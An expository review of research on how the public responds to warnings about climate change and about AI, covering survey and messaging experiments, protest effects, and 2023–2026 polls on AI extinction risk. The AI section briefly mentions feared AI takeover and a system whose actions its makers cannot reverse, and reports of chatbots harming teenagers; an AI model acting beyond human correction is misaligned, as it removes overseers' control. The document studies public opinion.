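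Interviews and questionnaires suggest a similar loss of momentum. *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (2010) reports that watching the film made a group of cinema-goers and a group of students more knowledgeable, more concerned and more willing to cut their own emissions. A month later, the students' willingness had not necessarily turned into action.

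The film may have mattered more through its effect on opinion. Jacobsen cites Pew polls in which the share of Americans who thought human activity was warming the earth rose from 41% to 50% between June and July 2006. He could not establish whether the film caused the rise. Gallup figures show that much of the concern of those years had gone by 2010. Some critics blame Gore, a Democrat, for making the issue partisan. The Conversation quotes Brulle rejecting that idea, and its review of the research concludes that the film's effects were real but short-lived.

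### Eleven messages in 63 countries

Studies of one film cannot show whether a better message would have worked. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, asked experts for the most promising ideas and tested eleven of them on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Each participant received, at random, one of the eleven or a control passage from a literary text. One message made climate change feel closer in time and place, another stressed the scientific consensus, and a third aroused negative emotions. Some participants wrote a letter to a member of a future generation.

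Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes from 0 to 100, and said whether they would share a fact about climate change on social media. Finally, they could have trees planted by picking out certain combinations of numbers on up to eight pages. The researchers paid for one tree per completed page. Because the task was dull, it measured participants' willingness to make an effort as well as their opinions.

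| Outcome | Most effective message | Change compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel closer | 2.3 points |
| Support for climate policy | Writing to a future generation | 2.6 points |
| Willingness to share information | Arousing negative emotions | 12.1% |
| Trees planted | None | No increase, and fewer trees with four of the messages |

Belief was already high, at about 86 out of 100, which left little room for it to rise. The messages raised belief most among people who were uncertain. Support for policy was harder to change among sceptics, and only the letter raised it across nearly the whole range of belief. Of the eleven messages, the negative one most increased participants' willingness to share information, but it reduced support for policy among people whose belief was low or moderate, which a campaigner who measured only sharing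 would miss.

The messages that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest to complete, so participants may have run out of patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time taken, five of the other messages appeared to increase planting. They had not planned this analysis, so its result needs a separate test. The experiment also could not measure how long any of the effects lasted, because participants answered everything in one sitting.

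These results make it hard to blame the low priority people give climate change on poor communication. Experts chose the messages and participants had agreed to pay attention, yet even the best messages moved belief and policy support by less than three points out of a hundred. A cheap message that moves millions of people by two points could still be worth sending. The experiment did not measure whether any message made people rank climate change higher among their country's problems.

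### The finite pool of worry

The polls also raise the question of whether people worry less about one danger when another arrives. According to the finite pool of worry hypothesis, more worry about one problem leaves less for others. Weber used it to warn that a campaign that succeeded in making climate change more frightening might reduce concern about other serious risks.

Weber's main evidence came from an experiment with Argentine farmers. They made planting decisions in two imaginary situations and rated from 0 to 10 how much they worried about politics, the weather and climate, and prices. The second situation differed only in adding a forecast of bad weather. The farmers worried more about the climate, but they also worried less about politics, which had not changed. Weber thought Americans had reacted similarly after the attacks of September 2001, when fear of terrorism seemed to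 reduce concern about the environment.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a much larger test of whether worry is finite, in which case worry about the disease should have displaced worry about the climate. In *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, after about three months of lockdown. Of four measures of how serious people thought climate change was, three did not change significantly and the fourth fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

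Meanwhile, people posted about the climate much less. Evensen and colleagues also examined 124 million British tweets and found that the share mentioning "climate" fell from 0.145% before March 2020 to 0.064% afterwards. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) reports that links about climate change fell from 0.25% to 0.05% of all links shared on Facebook in the United States. The number of these links also fell, so the drop in share wasn't only due to people sharing more about the virus. Interest recovered briefly in autumn 2020, during record wildfires in the American West.

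Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, measured both worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China. As people worried more about COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. An early presentation of the work, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), reported the same pattern for terrorism, which has no obvious connection with the virus. Weber, who had popularised the original hypothesis, and her colleagues concluded that attention is finite but that there is little evidence of a limit on worry.

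Some evidence still suggests that concern about climate change falls when other worries grow. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews studies in which climate concern fell during the recession that began in 2008, and one that found a small fall in Norway during the pandemic. The recession studies agree with Brulle and colleagues' findings about the economy. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a permanent worry for many Britons by 2020, whereas ten years earlier it was new enough for other worries to displace it.

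Błaszczyk and Dyczek analysed a survey of 2,014 Ukrainians in autumn 2023, more than a year and a half into the full-scale Russian invasion. About 56% of the people who said the war had changed their lives completely were highly worried about suffering bad weather linked to climate change in the next three years, compared with about 44% of those the war had affected least and about 40% of those in between. The most obvious prediction of the hypothesis therefore failed. But the survey questioned people only once, and people who are anxious by temperament may report both a greater effect from the war and more worry about the weather.

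Together, these studies suggest that a war or a pandemic reduces public attention to climate change more than it reduces agreement with climate campaigners. Governments and newspapers respond to public attention, so losing it can still matter.

### Pluralistic ignorance and the spiral of silence

People may also say little about climate change because of what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, in which most people hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not share it.

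For a 2022 article in *Nature Communications*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber asked 6,119 Americans to estimate what percentage of Americans supported policies such as a carbon tax and a requirement to generate all electricity from renewable sources. Actual support was between 66% and 80%, depending on the policy, but the average estimates were between 37% and 43%, and even Democrats guessed too low.

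People around the world make the same error. Andre, Boneva, Chopra and Falk reported in *Nature Climate Change* in 2024 that, of about 130,000 people interviewed in 125 countries, 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. On average, respondents thought only 43% of people in their country would.

The guesses may not have been wholly wrong. People can say yes to an interviewer without paying anything, and far fewer than 69% give away 1% of their income for the climate. Someone who guesses 43% may be estimating how many of her neighbours would actually pay, and even that may be too high. The studies do show that people underestimate how much support others express, which is what matters for whether they feel free to speak.

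In 1974 the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described how such an error could grow through what she called the spiral of silence. People watch for signs of which opinions are popular, and those who think theirs is unpopular keep quiet because they fear isolation. Their silence makes the opinion seem even rarer, so more people who hold it stop mentioning it.

In a 2016 report by the Yale and George Mason programmes, more than half of the Americans who were interested in global warming or thought it important said they rarely or never talked about it with family and friends. Geiger and Swim (2016) found that students who wrongly thought their peers were unconcerned were less willing to discuss the subject, partly because they expected to seem less competent. In general, though, people's willingness to express an opinion seems to depend only weakly on whether they think others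 agree with it. Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski (2018) combined 66 studies of this effect, known as the spiral of silence, and found a correlation of only about 0.1.

If pluralistic ignorance keeps people quiet, telling them how many others agree with them should help. Of the eleven messages Vlasceanu and colleagues tested, one did this, and it was among the five that seemed to increase tree planting once they allowed for the time each message took. Otherwise, messages about what other people do or think had disappointing results. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* examined three of them across many countries. None significantly raised belief in climate change, one raised support for policy, and one reduced tree planting. Learning that most people agree may reassure people who already want to speak, but it doesn't give them a new reason to want to.

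### Silence in a Norwegian town

The American sociologist Kari Norgaard studied another kind of silence. She spent the winter of 2000–01 in a rural community in western Norway, which she described in *Living in Denial* (2011) under the name Bygdaby. She interviewed residents, read the local newspapers, and listened to what people talked about at political meetings and in daily life.

The winter was unusually warm. Snow came late, the ski slopes opened with artificial snow, and the lake did not freeze well enough for ice fishing. Norwegians were among the best-educated and most politically active people in the world. Residents did not doubt the science, and they readily connected the weather with global warming when Norgaard asked. Yet they wrote few letters about it to the newspaper, did not press their politicians, and changed little in their daily lives. When the subject came up in conversation,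 people tended to drop it after a remark or a joke about the weather.

In interviews, residents said that climate change made them fear for the future and feel helpless to change it. They also felt guilty, because they thought of themselves as living close to nature, yet their country was growing rich by selling oil and gas. Talking about climate change would have meant showing these feelings in company where people were expected to be cheerful, competent and in control. Teachers, for example, felt they ought to give their pupils hope.

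Norgaard called this "socially organized denial". People accepted the facts and their seriousness, but followed unspoken rules about what to say and feel that helped keep the subject out of everyday life. They also had ready arguments for putting it aside, for instance that Norway was small and that the United States polluted far more. Lifton's theory of psychic numbing concerns an individual's mind, whereas Norgaard described how people in Bygdaby helped one another not to dwell on the danger.

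Correcting pluralistic ignorance would not do much for a town like this one either. Residents could have learned that all their neighbours were worried and still avoided the subject so as not to spoil an evening. A sense of efficacy seems more relevant, since helplessness was one of the feelings they wanted to avoid.

Fieldwork in one town can show how such silence works but not how common it is, and its findings depend heavily on the researcher's interpretation. Fiske's warning that worried researchers may see suppression where there is none applies here too. Norgaard's strongest reply is that residents spoke of guilt and fear. But a sociologist's questions about global warming may bring up feelings that seldom trouble people at other times.

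### Disruptive protest

Protesters who block a road can force people to talk about a subject they would otherwise avoid. In April 2019 the British group Extinction Rebellion occupied bridges and junctions in central London for more than a week, and the police made over a thousand arrests. By June, 27% of Britons in a YouGov survey named the environment as one of the country's three most important issues, a record at the time. School strikes and a television documentary by David Attenborough also drew attention to climate change that spring, so the increase cannot be attributed to the protests alone.

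Evensen and colleagues finished the first round of interviews with their British panel three days before the occupation began. Fourteen months later, the panel thought climate change was about as serious as before. Those who had heard of Extinction Rebellion or the school strikes had not changed their minds more than others. The pandemic may have hidden an earlier rise, but the protests seem to have had no lasting effect on how serious people thought the problem was.

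Experiments suggest that disruptive protest reduces support for the protesters. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff described protests for several causes to American participants and varied the protesters' behaviour. Tactics such as blocking traffic or damaging property drew attention but made participants identify less with the protesters and support their movement less. The effect was not limited to unpopular causes.

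Moderate groups may benefit from the contrast with radical ones. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found in two experiments, one of them about climate change, that participants supported a moderate group more after reading that another group in the same movement used radical tactics. Radical demands did not have this effect.

Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and Ozden (2024) tested the idea on a real campaign in Britain, using surveys of the same 1,415 people before and after a series of protests. In November 2022, activists from Just Stop Oil, which demanded an end to new oil and gas projects, stopped traffic on several days by climbing gantries above the M25 motorway around London. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and it rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. Support for climate policies did not measurably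 change. A United Nations climate summit in the same weeks may account for part of the rise, but it is less clear why the summit would have had a larger effect on people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil.

People report a worse effect from protests when pollsters ask them directly. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in November 2022, after activists threw soup at a Van Gogh painting in London, 46% of Americans said that disruptive protests reduced their support for efforts to deal with climate change, and 13% said the protests increased it. But people are poor judges of what changes their minds, and many of the 46% may have already opposed such efforts or been expressing dislike of the protesters. The British study, which compared people's answers before and after a protest, found no such loss of support.

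YouGov polls in 2023 found that most Britons had an unfavourable view of Just Stop Oil. Parliament passed laws that year giving the police more power over disruptive protests, and in 2024 a court sent five activists to prison for four or five years for planning the M25 blockade. In March 2025 Just Stop Oil announced that it would stop its protests, saying that the government had adopted its demand for no new oil and gas licences. The Labour Party had made that promise before it won the 2024 election, but its leaders had also criticised the group's tactics. No study has separated the influence of the blockades from that of the quieter lobbying at the same time.

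## Warnings about AI reach the public, 2014 to 2024

Unlike most climate campaigners, many of the researchers who first worried about advanced AI doubted that the public should hear their warnings. For years they tried to persuade one another and their colleagues in computer science, and some discouraged people who wanted to address a wider audience. In 2023 many of them began to warn the public, and within a few months newspapers around the world were reporting that AI might cause human extinction.

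### Why many researchers avoided publicity

Existential risk from AI became news in 2014. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that surpass human intelligence. The physicist Stephen Hawking also warned about AI, as did the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who called it "potentially more dangerous than nukes". By December the media were "buzzing" with the subject, according to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). Metz (2018) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, thought Musk was an alarmist and invited him to dinner in November 2014.

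Some writers mocked the warnings. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a blog post by Scott Alexander, quotes one article that imagined an expert facepalming at Musk and Hawking, and another stressing that neither man was an AI researcher. Alexander complained that such articles kept quoting the same few sceptics.

Even careful statements about AI risk drew alarmed headlines. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with dangerous technologies, gathered leading AI developers in Puerto Rico. It admitted no journalists, so that people could speak candidly, according to its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The institute also published a mild open letter on research to make AI safe and beneficial. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* found nothing ominous in the letter but much panic in the headlines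 about it, and accused the BBC of a "falsehood".

Nearly two years later, Dafoe and Russell (2016) were still correcting the press in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Journalists wrote about machines that become conscious and turn malevolent, but Dafoe and Russell feared a system that pursues the goals people gave it so intelligently that those people cannot foresee or reverse what it does.

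Ridicule was also a problem at work. A contributor to *The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML* recalled that raising the dangers of advanced AI was a faux pas, even over lunch. It distracted colleagues, implied that their work was harmful, and marked the speaker as a member of an odd and unpopular group. In *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023), the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours admitted to ten years of worry about sounding like "sci fi".

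In a discussion of *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, one reader gave climate research as a warning about politics, describing researchers who would not admit mistakes or criticise one another because right-wing media would use it against them. AI safety researchers would be hurt even more by losing open debate, because they still disagreed about basic questions.

Some feared that warning people that a machine could become powerful enough to take over the world might lead some of them to try to build it first. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race and found that it became more dangerous as more teams joined and as they learned more about one another's progress. The fear proved partly right. Musk helped to found OpenAI in 2015 because he distrusted Google's lead in AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said that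 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about AI, had played an important part in the decision to start the company. But Musk and Altman had followed a small specialist debate, so avoiding public warnings would not have stopped them.

Others thought that public opinion would not matter. In 2023 readers of the forum LessWrong discussed *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared* for the arrival of public interest. Some recalled that many researchers had expected AI to improve itself too fast for governments to react, and so had seen technical work as the only hope. The field was also very small, and many of its members were computer scientists with no particular talent for talking to the public. One participant pointed out that for 15 years voters had cared far more about the economy and health care than about AI, and nothing suggested that this would suddenly change.

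These are mostly recollections made after the reluctance had begun to look like a mistake, so hindsight may have coloured them. The reluctance was never universal. Rob Miles had been explaining AI safety on YouTube since 2017, and the journalist Kelsey Piper had covered it for Vox since 2018. *The Social Alignment Problem* argues that most insiders assumed public outreach was hopeless before anyone seriously tried it.

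### The letter and the statement of 2023

After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, people could converse with a machine themselves instead of hearing from philosophers that it might be possible. A researcher at an AI company wrote in the LessWrong discussion that he had expected the subject to become mainstream eventually, but the speed surprised him. If he had foreseen it, he said, he would have wanted campaigners to have larger demands ready.

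By 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute had written a second open letter, which called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than a thousand people in technology and research soon signed it, including Elon Musk, but no leading laboratory paused. A week later, *Time* magazine published an article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that six months was far too short and that governments should shut down such work everywhere.

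YouGov asked 20,810 American adults about the letter in early April. It found that 69% supported a six-month pause, 13% opposed one, and 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Critics objected that earlier questions had suggested the danger to respondents, so YouGov surveyed another 1,000 people between 7 and 11 April, changing the order of the questions and testing three wordings. This time, support for a pause was between 57% and 61%, and concern about extinction was again 46%.

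The same poll gives a reason to read the second result cautiously. When asked about human extinction in general, 43% were concerned, fewer than were concerned about extinction by AI alone. A quarter of Americans were also concerned about extinction by alien invasion. Naming a cause seems to make people more worried, as Blue Rose Research later found with job losses.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults that month and estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Yet 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed one, even though the question mentioned that some technology leaders disagreed with the letter.

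On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak freely about the danger. Their support answered the old objection that nobody working on AI was worried about it.

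Rethink Priorities polled 2,407 American adults again on 2 and 3 June, and estimated that 59% agreed with the CAIS statement and 26% disagreed. Its *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that those who disagreed most often thought other problems mattered more. About 23% of them rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 9% thought that people would keep it under control.

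But Rethink Priorities found hardly any change in daily worry. The share who worried at most a little was 68%, compared with 71% in April, estimated the same way. A randomly chosen American in June had a 52% chance of being more worried than one in April, just above the 50% expected if nothing had changed. Three days may have been too short for the statement to affect people's worry, but the seven weeks between the surveys also included news of Hinton's resignation, and that doesn't seem to have made most people much more worried either.

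Americans in the June poll also estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their average estimate was 26%, but half of them answered below about 15%, and the most common answer was around 1%.

### The press and the first protests

News articles about AI mentioned danger somewhat more often after ChatGPT's release. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) sorted the language of these articles by the kind of situation it described, such as giving a warning or running a risk. The share of these descriptions that involved danger rose from 1.76% before the release to 2.19% afterwards, an increase of about a quarter from a low base.

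Journalists also referred more often to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without explaining them. Readers could therefore learn that AI was dangerous without learning how it might do harm, which is only partial awareness.

The first street protests were small. The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded the group PauseAI that spring, and its members demonstrated outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels in May. In November they gathered at Bletchley Park, where the British government was holding an international AI safety summit. Protests of this size could hardly have affected national polls, but the protesters could claim that many people agreed with them. PauseAI's *Polls and surveys* cites a survey in which 71% of respondents supported public campaigns to slow AI development.

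Opinions differ on how much 2023 achieved. Some participants in the LessWrong discussion thought public communication had gone remarkably well, because leading scientists had signed the statement and the British government was paying for safety research. But Wilson, who ran a small study of how people respond to an article on superintelligence, later wrote that existential risk had "mostly dropped out" of the major media's conversations. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that warnings about extinction never produced lasting mobilisation.

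### Counting the people who think of AI unprompted

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to make the public more aware of such dangers, began its surveys in December 2022. Without mentioning AI, it asks American adults to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, starting with the most probable. It counts anyone who writes "AI", "robots" or "computers" as aware of the risk from AI, but considers "technology" too vague.

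Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports four surveys in which the share of respondents naming AI as an existential risk rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports a further rise to 34% in 2026.

With samples of about 300, chance alone can move such a figure by three to five percentage points in either direction. The rises between the first two surveys and between 2024 and 2025 are probably real, but the three-point rise from April 2023 to April 2024 could easily be chance. Most of the alarm of 2023, including the CAIS statement and the summit, fell within those twelve months, so it had little visible effect on this measure.

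The Existential Risk Observatory calls its method rough. Some participants do not take every question seriously and some contradict themselves, so the author gives little weight to any single percentage and more to the trend. The participants come from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. A reader of the Observatory's *Paper Summary* warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. A constant bias of this kind could not by itself produce a rise. But people who earn money online may have come across new AI systems sooner than other people, which would make the rise look faster than it was.

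Readers also objected that someone may know the arguments about AI and still think three other dangers are more likely. The Observatory's author agreed, but doubted that this affected many people, since few worry about even three ways humanity could end. He had also tried asking participants for probabilities, but many gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they saw no existential risk from AI.

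The disagreement is partly about what "awareness" means. The Observatory's measure is closer to salience, because it records what comes to mind once someone has raised the subject of extinction. Its figures therefore understate how many people have heard of the risk and greatly overstate how many think about it on an ordinary day.

British surveys suggest that the format of the question affects the answers. In summer 2024 Rethink Priorities put almost the same question to 1,452 adults and weighted the answers to match the population. An estimated 9% named AI. A year earlier, when YouGov gave Britons a list of possible causes, about 17% chose AI or robots. People may seldom think of AI themselves but find it plausible once someone suggests it. Or they may think of it but not mention it for fear of looking silly, like the researchers of ten years earlier.

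### Testing articles and videos

The Observatory also tested whether news coverage could make people think of AI. Its first study, by Alexia Georgiadis, recruited 500 American and Dutch participants. They listed three possible causes of extinction and estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction within a century. They then read an article or watched a video about the danger and answered both questions again. Georgiadis counted a participant's awareness as higher if the participant named AI for the first time or moved it up the list.

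By this measure, awareness rose in 40% of participants on average, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item. The average estimated probability of extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Participants became no more likely to want the military involved in developing AI, which mildly eases the concern that warnings would feed a race.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, 50 for each item, and added a question about concern.

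| Item | Share whose awareness rose | Rise in average estimated probability, in percentage points | Rise in average concern, from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist*, on stopping AI from "going rogue" | 52% | About 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN, interview with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, interview with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| *Time*, article by Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| *Time*, article by Barten and Yampolskiy | Between 30% and 48% | About 4 | 1.3 |
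| Fox News, article on Hinton | About 30% | About 4 | 0.9 |
| Fox News, video of the White House's response | About 30% | About 8 | 0.7 |

The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets are more persuasive. More than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC and *Time*, compared with roughly 58% for Fox News. But the items also differed in length, speaker and argument, and longer ones tended to work better. With only 50 people per item, the sample is too small to rank the top four. Yudkowsky's article, the most extreme of the seven, did about as well as the moderate ones, so there is no sign that its bleakness put readers off.

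The design probably exaggerated all the effects. People who have just read an article on AI and extinction are very likely to include AI when asked to list causes of extinction. The study had no control group that read something else, which would have shown how much answers change when people are simply asked the same question twice. The Observatory acknowledges that it relied on participants' self-reports and measured only immediate effects.

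It did not follow up with participants to see whether the awareness lasted. The summary of the first study cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but surveys of the wider public give some reason to doubt that they lasted a year. If a single article could make 40% of readers more aware, a year of prominent coverage should have moved the national figure by much more than three points, unless most people never saw such articles or saw them and forgot.

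### AI among other dangers

The best baseline from before ChatGPT is a survey of 2,000 American adults in June 2018, which Zhang and Dafoe (2019) describe in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. Each respondent rated five of 15 global risks by their likelihood within ten years and the damage they would do. Harm from AI tied with synthetic biology as the least likely, and only climate change had a lower average rating for damage (Center for the Governance of AI, *Appendix C*).

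The table compares this result with later surveys. The surveys asked different questions, so the table shows how AI ranked among other dangers but cannot show a trend.

| Survey | What respondents did | Result for AI | Highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe, United States, 2018 | Estimated the likelihood of global risks within ten years | 45% on average, joint last of 15 | Natural disasters, 69% |
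| YouGov, United States, April 2023 | Said how concerned they were about nine threats to humanity | 46% concerned, fifth | Nuclear weapons and world war, 66% each |
| Rethink Priorities, United States, April 2023 | Chose the most likely cause of extinction | 4%, last of five specific causes | Nuclear war, 42% |
| Rethink Priorities, Britain, 2024 | Named three likely causes of extinction | 9% | Climate change, 58% |

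In April 2023, 46% of Americans were concerned that AI might end humanity, 12% of the Observatory's participants put it among three likely causes of human extinction, and 4% thought it the most likely cause. All three figures date from the weeks after the pause letter, when the subject was unusually prominent.

Zhang and Dafoe offer two explanations for the low rating in 2018. Americans may not have thought AI very dangerous, or they may have expected the danger to come after the ten years the survey asked about. The second explanation has some support, since 12% of respondents thought that machines able to do almost all human jobs would be extremely bad for humanity, possibly causing extinction.

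In another part of the survey, respondents rated the importance of 13 problems that governments and companies might have to manage. They rated the failure of a critical AI system that kills at least a tenth of humanity lowest, slightly behind job losses and well behind data privacy. Zhang and Dafoe infer that people rated it low because it seemed unlikely. A warning that makes the harm sound worse would do little to make it seem more likely.

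The survey also included an early test of warnings about AI. Some respondents read a short article in which Hawking urged countries to use AI for the good of all people and not to destroy civilisation. The article had no effect on whether they wanted the United States to invest more in military AI or to cooperate with China. An article that quoted Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war slightly reduced support for investment in military AI.

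None of these surveys asked people to weigh AI against rent, wages or health care. When pollsters made that comparison in the first half of 2026, AI still ranked near the bottom, although the share of people who named it as a possible cause of extinction had more than tripled since 2022. The two results are compatible because the Observatory's extinction question is about the next hundred years, not the country's current problems.

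## Extinction or everyday harm: tests of what moves people, 2025 to 2026

Voters ranked AI low among their priorities, and campaigners disagreed about how to change that. Some wanted to explain the danger of extinction to many more people. Others thought this message would never move most of the public and that campaigns should talk about jobs and children instead.

In November 2025 Trippenbach and three colleagues made the fullest case for talking about everyday harms. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to make the public care about responsible AI. They accept that AI could cause human extinction, so they disagree with other campaigners more about tactics than about the danger.

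### The argument for jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when voters pay little attention to an issue, officials and lobbyists largely settle it among themselves, which in the United States currently favours the technology companies. Strict AI laws therefore need public pressure. The researchers give three psychological reasons why warnings about extinction have not created that pressure, even though the CAIS statement made news around the world.

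They draw on terror management theory to argue that people avoid reminders of death, and that most dismiss a message as blunt as "everyone dies".

They also argue that people underestimate exponential growth. According to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete on their own has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the tasks would be 64 times as long after three and a half years. Someone who expected the length to grow by the same amount every seven months would predict tasks only seven times as long, and would find a forecast of sudden, drastic change absurd.

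Finally, they argue that people engage poorly with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, but most people can imagine losing a job, and parents can imagine a chatbot harming their child. News of real cases also makes these harms easy to recall, and people tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples.

The last step in the argument is that laws prompted by everyday harms could also help to prevent a catastrophe such as extinction. Public anger about chatbots and teenage suicide, for instance, could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to the way separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a single environmental cause, but they say nobody can count on it happening again.

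### Eighteen messages compared

On 20 and 21 October 2025 they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly picked messages and asked which were most and least likely to make the participant act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Participants saw each message three or four times on average, alongside different messages. This technique, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly.

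| Theme | Result | Where it did relatively well |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average score | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | Also high, and the most consistent across its three messages | People aged 65 and over, women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters, the oldest participants |
| Inequality | More often chosen as least persuasive | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often chosen as least persuasive, mostly because of one message | People aged 35 to 44 |
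| Existential risk | Lowest average score | People aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six |

According to the paper's abstract, existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, but in the results section it ranks worst or second worst in most groups and fourth among the youngest adults. In both accounts, the theme performed poorly in most groups.

The meaning of this result is less clear, because the method yields only relative scores. Even the lowest-scoring message might persuade many people. The test had no control group and did not measure whether any message changed people's minds. It also left out some of the public's main worries. In early 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that Americans who expected AI to harm their data privacy outnumbered those who expected it to help by 50 percentage points, about the same margin as for the number of jobs in the country.

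### The survey and the search data

Trippenbach and colleagues also drew on the Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Of those surveyed, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on human relationships. Among parents, 69% worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI. Futurion (2026) reported that in a survey a year later, Swedes were most pessimistic about AI's effects on disinformation and unemployment, and more pessimistic about unemployment than people in the five countries surveyed earlier.

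These figures do little to show that everyday harms worry people more. Trippenbach and colleagues say that in various polls, including Seismic's, around 60% were concerned about losing control of AI, as many as were concerned about relationships. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post that defends their conclusion, cites Seismic for a fall in concern about loss of control from 67% to 36% in two years. The two descriptions can't both be right if they refer to the same question. Small changes in wording can produce gaps of this size, so the reported fall is weak evidence that warnings about extinction have backfired.

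To find a promising audience, Seismic sorted its respondents into twenty groups by their answers to fifteen questions about AI and society. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend two of these groups as audiences because they are worried about AI and unusually active in politics. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI a lot and fear for their own jobs. "World Guardians", who are older and better off, don't think their own jobs are especially vulnerable, so a campaign is unlikely to reach them by warning that AI will take their jobs. But they are almost twice as likely as other people to fear that AI will make life harder for future generations.

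The remaining evidence comes from Google searches between August 2021 and September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked at a very low level in May 2023, when CAIS published its statement, and the Bletchley Park summit made little difference. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much higher in August 2025, when newspapers reported on the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero, rose at the same time.

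People who hear about a death often search for the story, while someone alarmed by the CAIS statement might have searched for "Geoffrey Hinton" or "AI risk", so the comparison exaggerates the difference in interest. But the rise in searches for regulation suggests that a particular tragedy made some people think about laws. Searches for "AI extinction" also rose slightly that month. Trippenbach and colleagues treat this as a side effect of the suicide story, although it might equally be a small sign that one worry about AI leads to another.

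### Whether the psychology explains the failure

Terror management theory is a weak foundation. Its classic experiment failed to replicate in a large study, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge having no direct evidence that the theory applies to AI. Their results also fit it poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored higher than messages about existential risk, though both concern mass death. Focus group participants kept returning to teenage suicides, so they evidently could face the subject of death when they found the story believable.

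In 2023, 36% of people who disagreed with the CAIS statement on extinction risk told Rethink Priorities that other problems mattered more, and they often named climate change. This suggests they were ranking problems rather than avoiding a frightening subject, since someone trying not to think about catastrophe would be unlikely to bring up another one. People don't always know their own motives, but this answer is consistent with polls in which AI ranks below other issues.

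Psychologists have good evidence that people underestimate exponential growth. This bias is a less convincing explanation for low interest in AI, since people can fear a very powerful machine without predicting how fast AI will improve. Blue Rose Research found that 69% of Americans thought that AI smarter than humans would be mostly harmful. In Jain's poll, nearly all the voters who expected extinction still ranked other issues higher. The bias could still matter by leading people to think that the danger is decades off and can wait.

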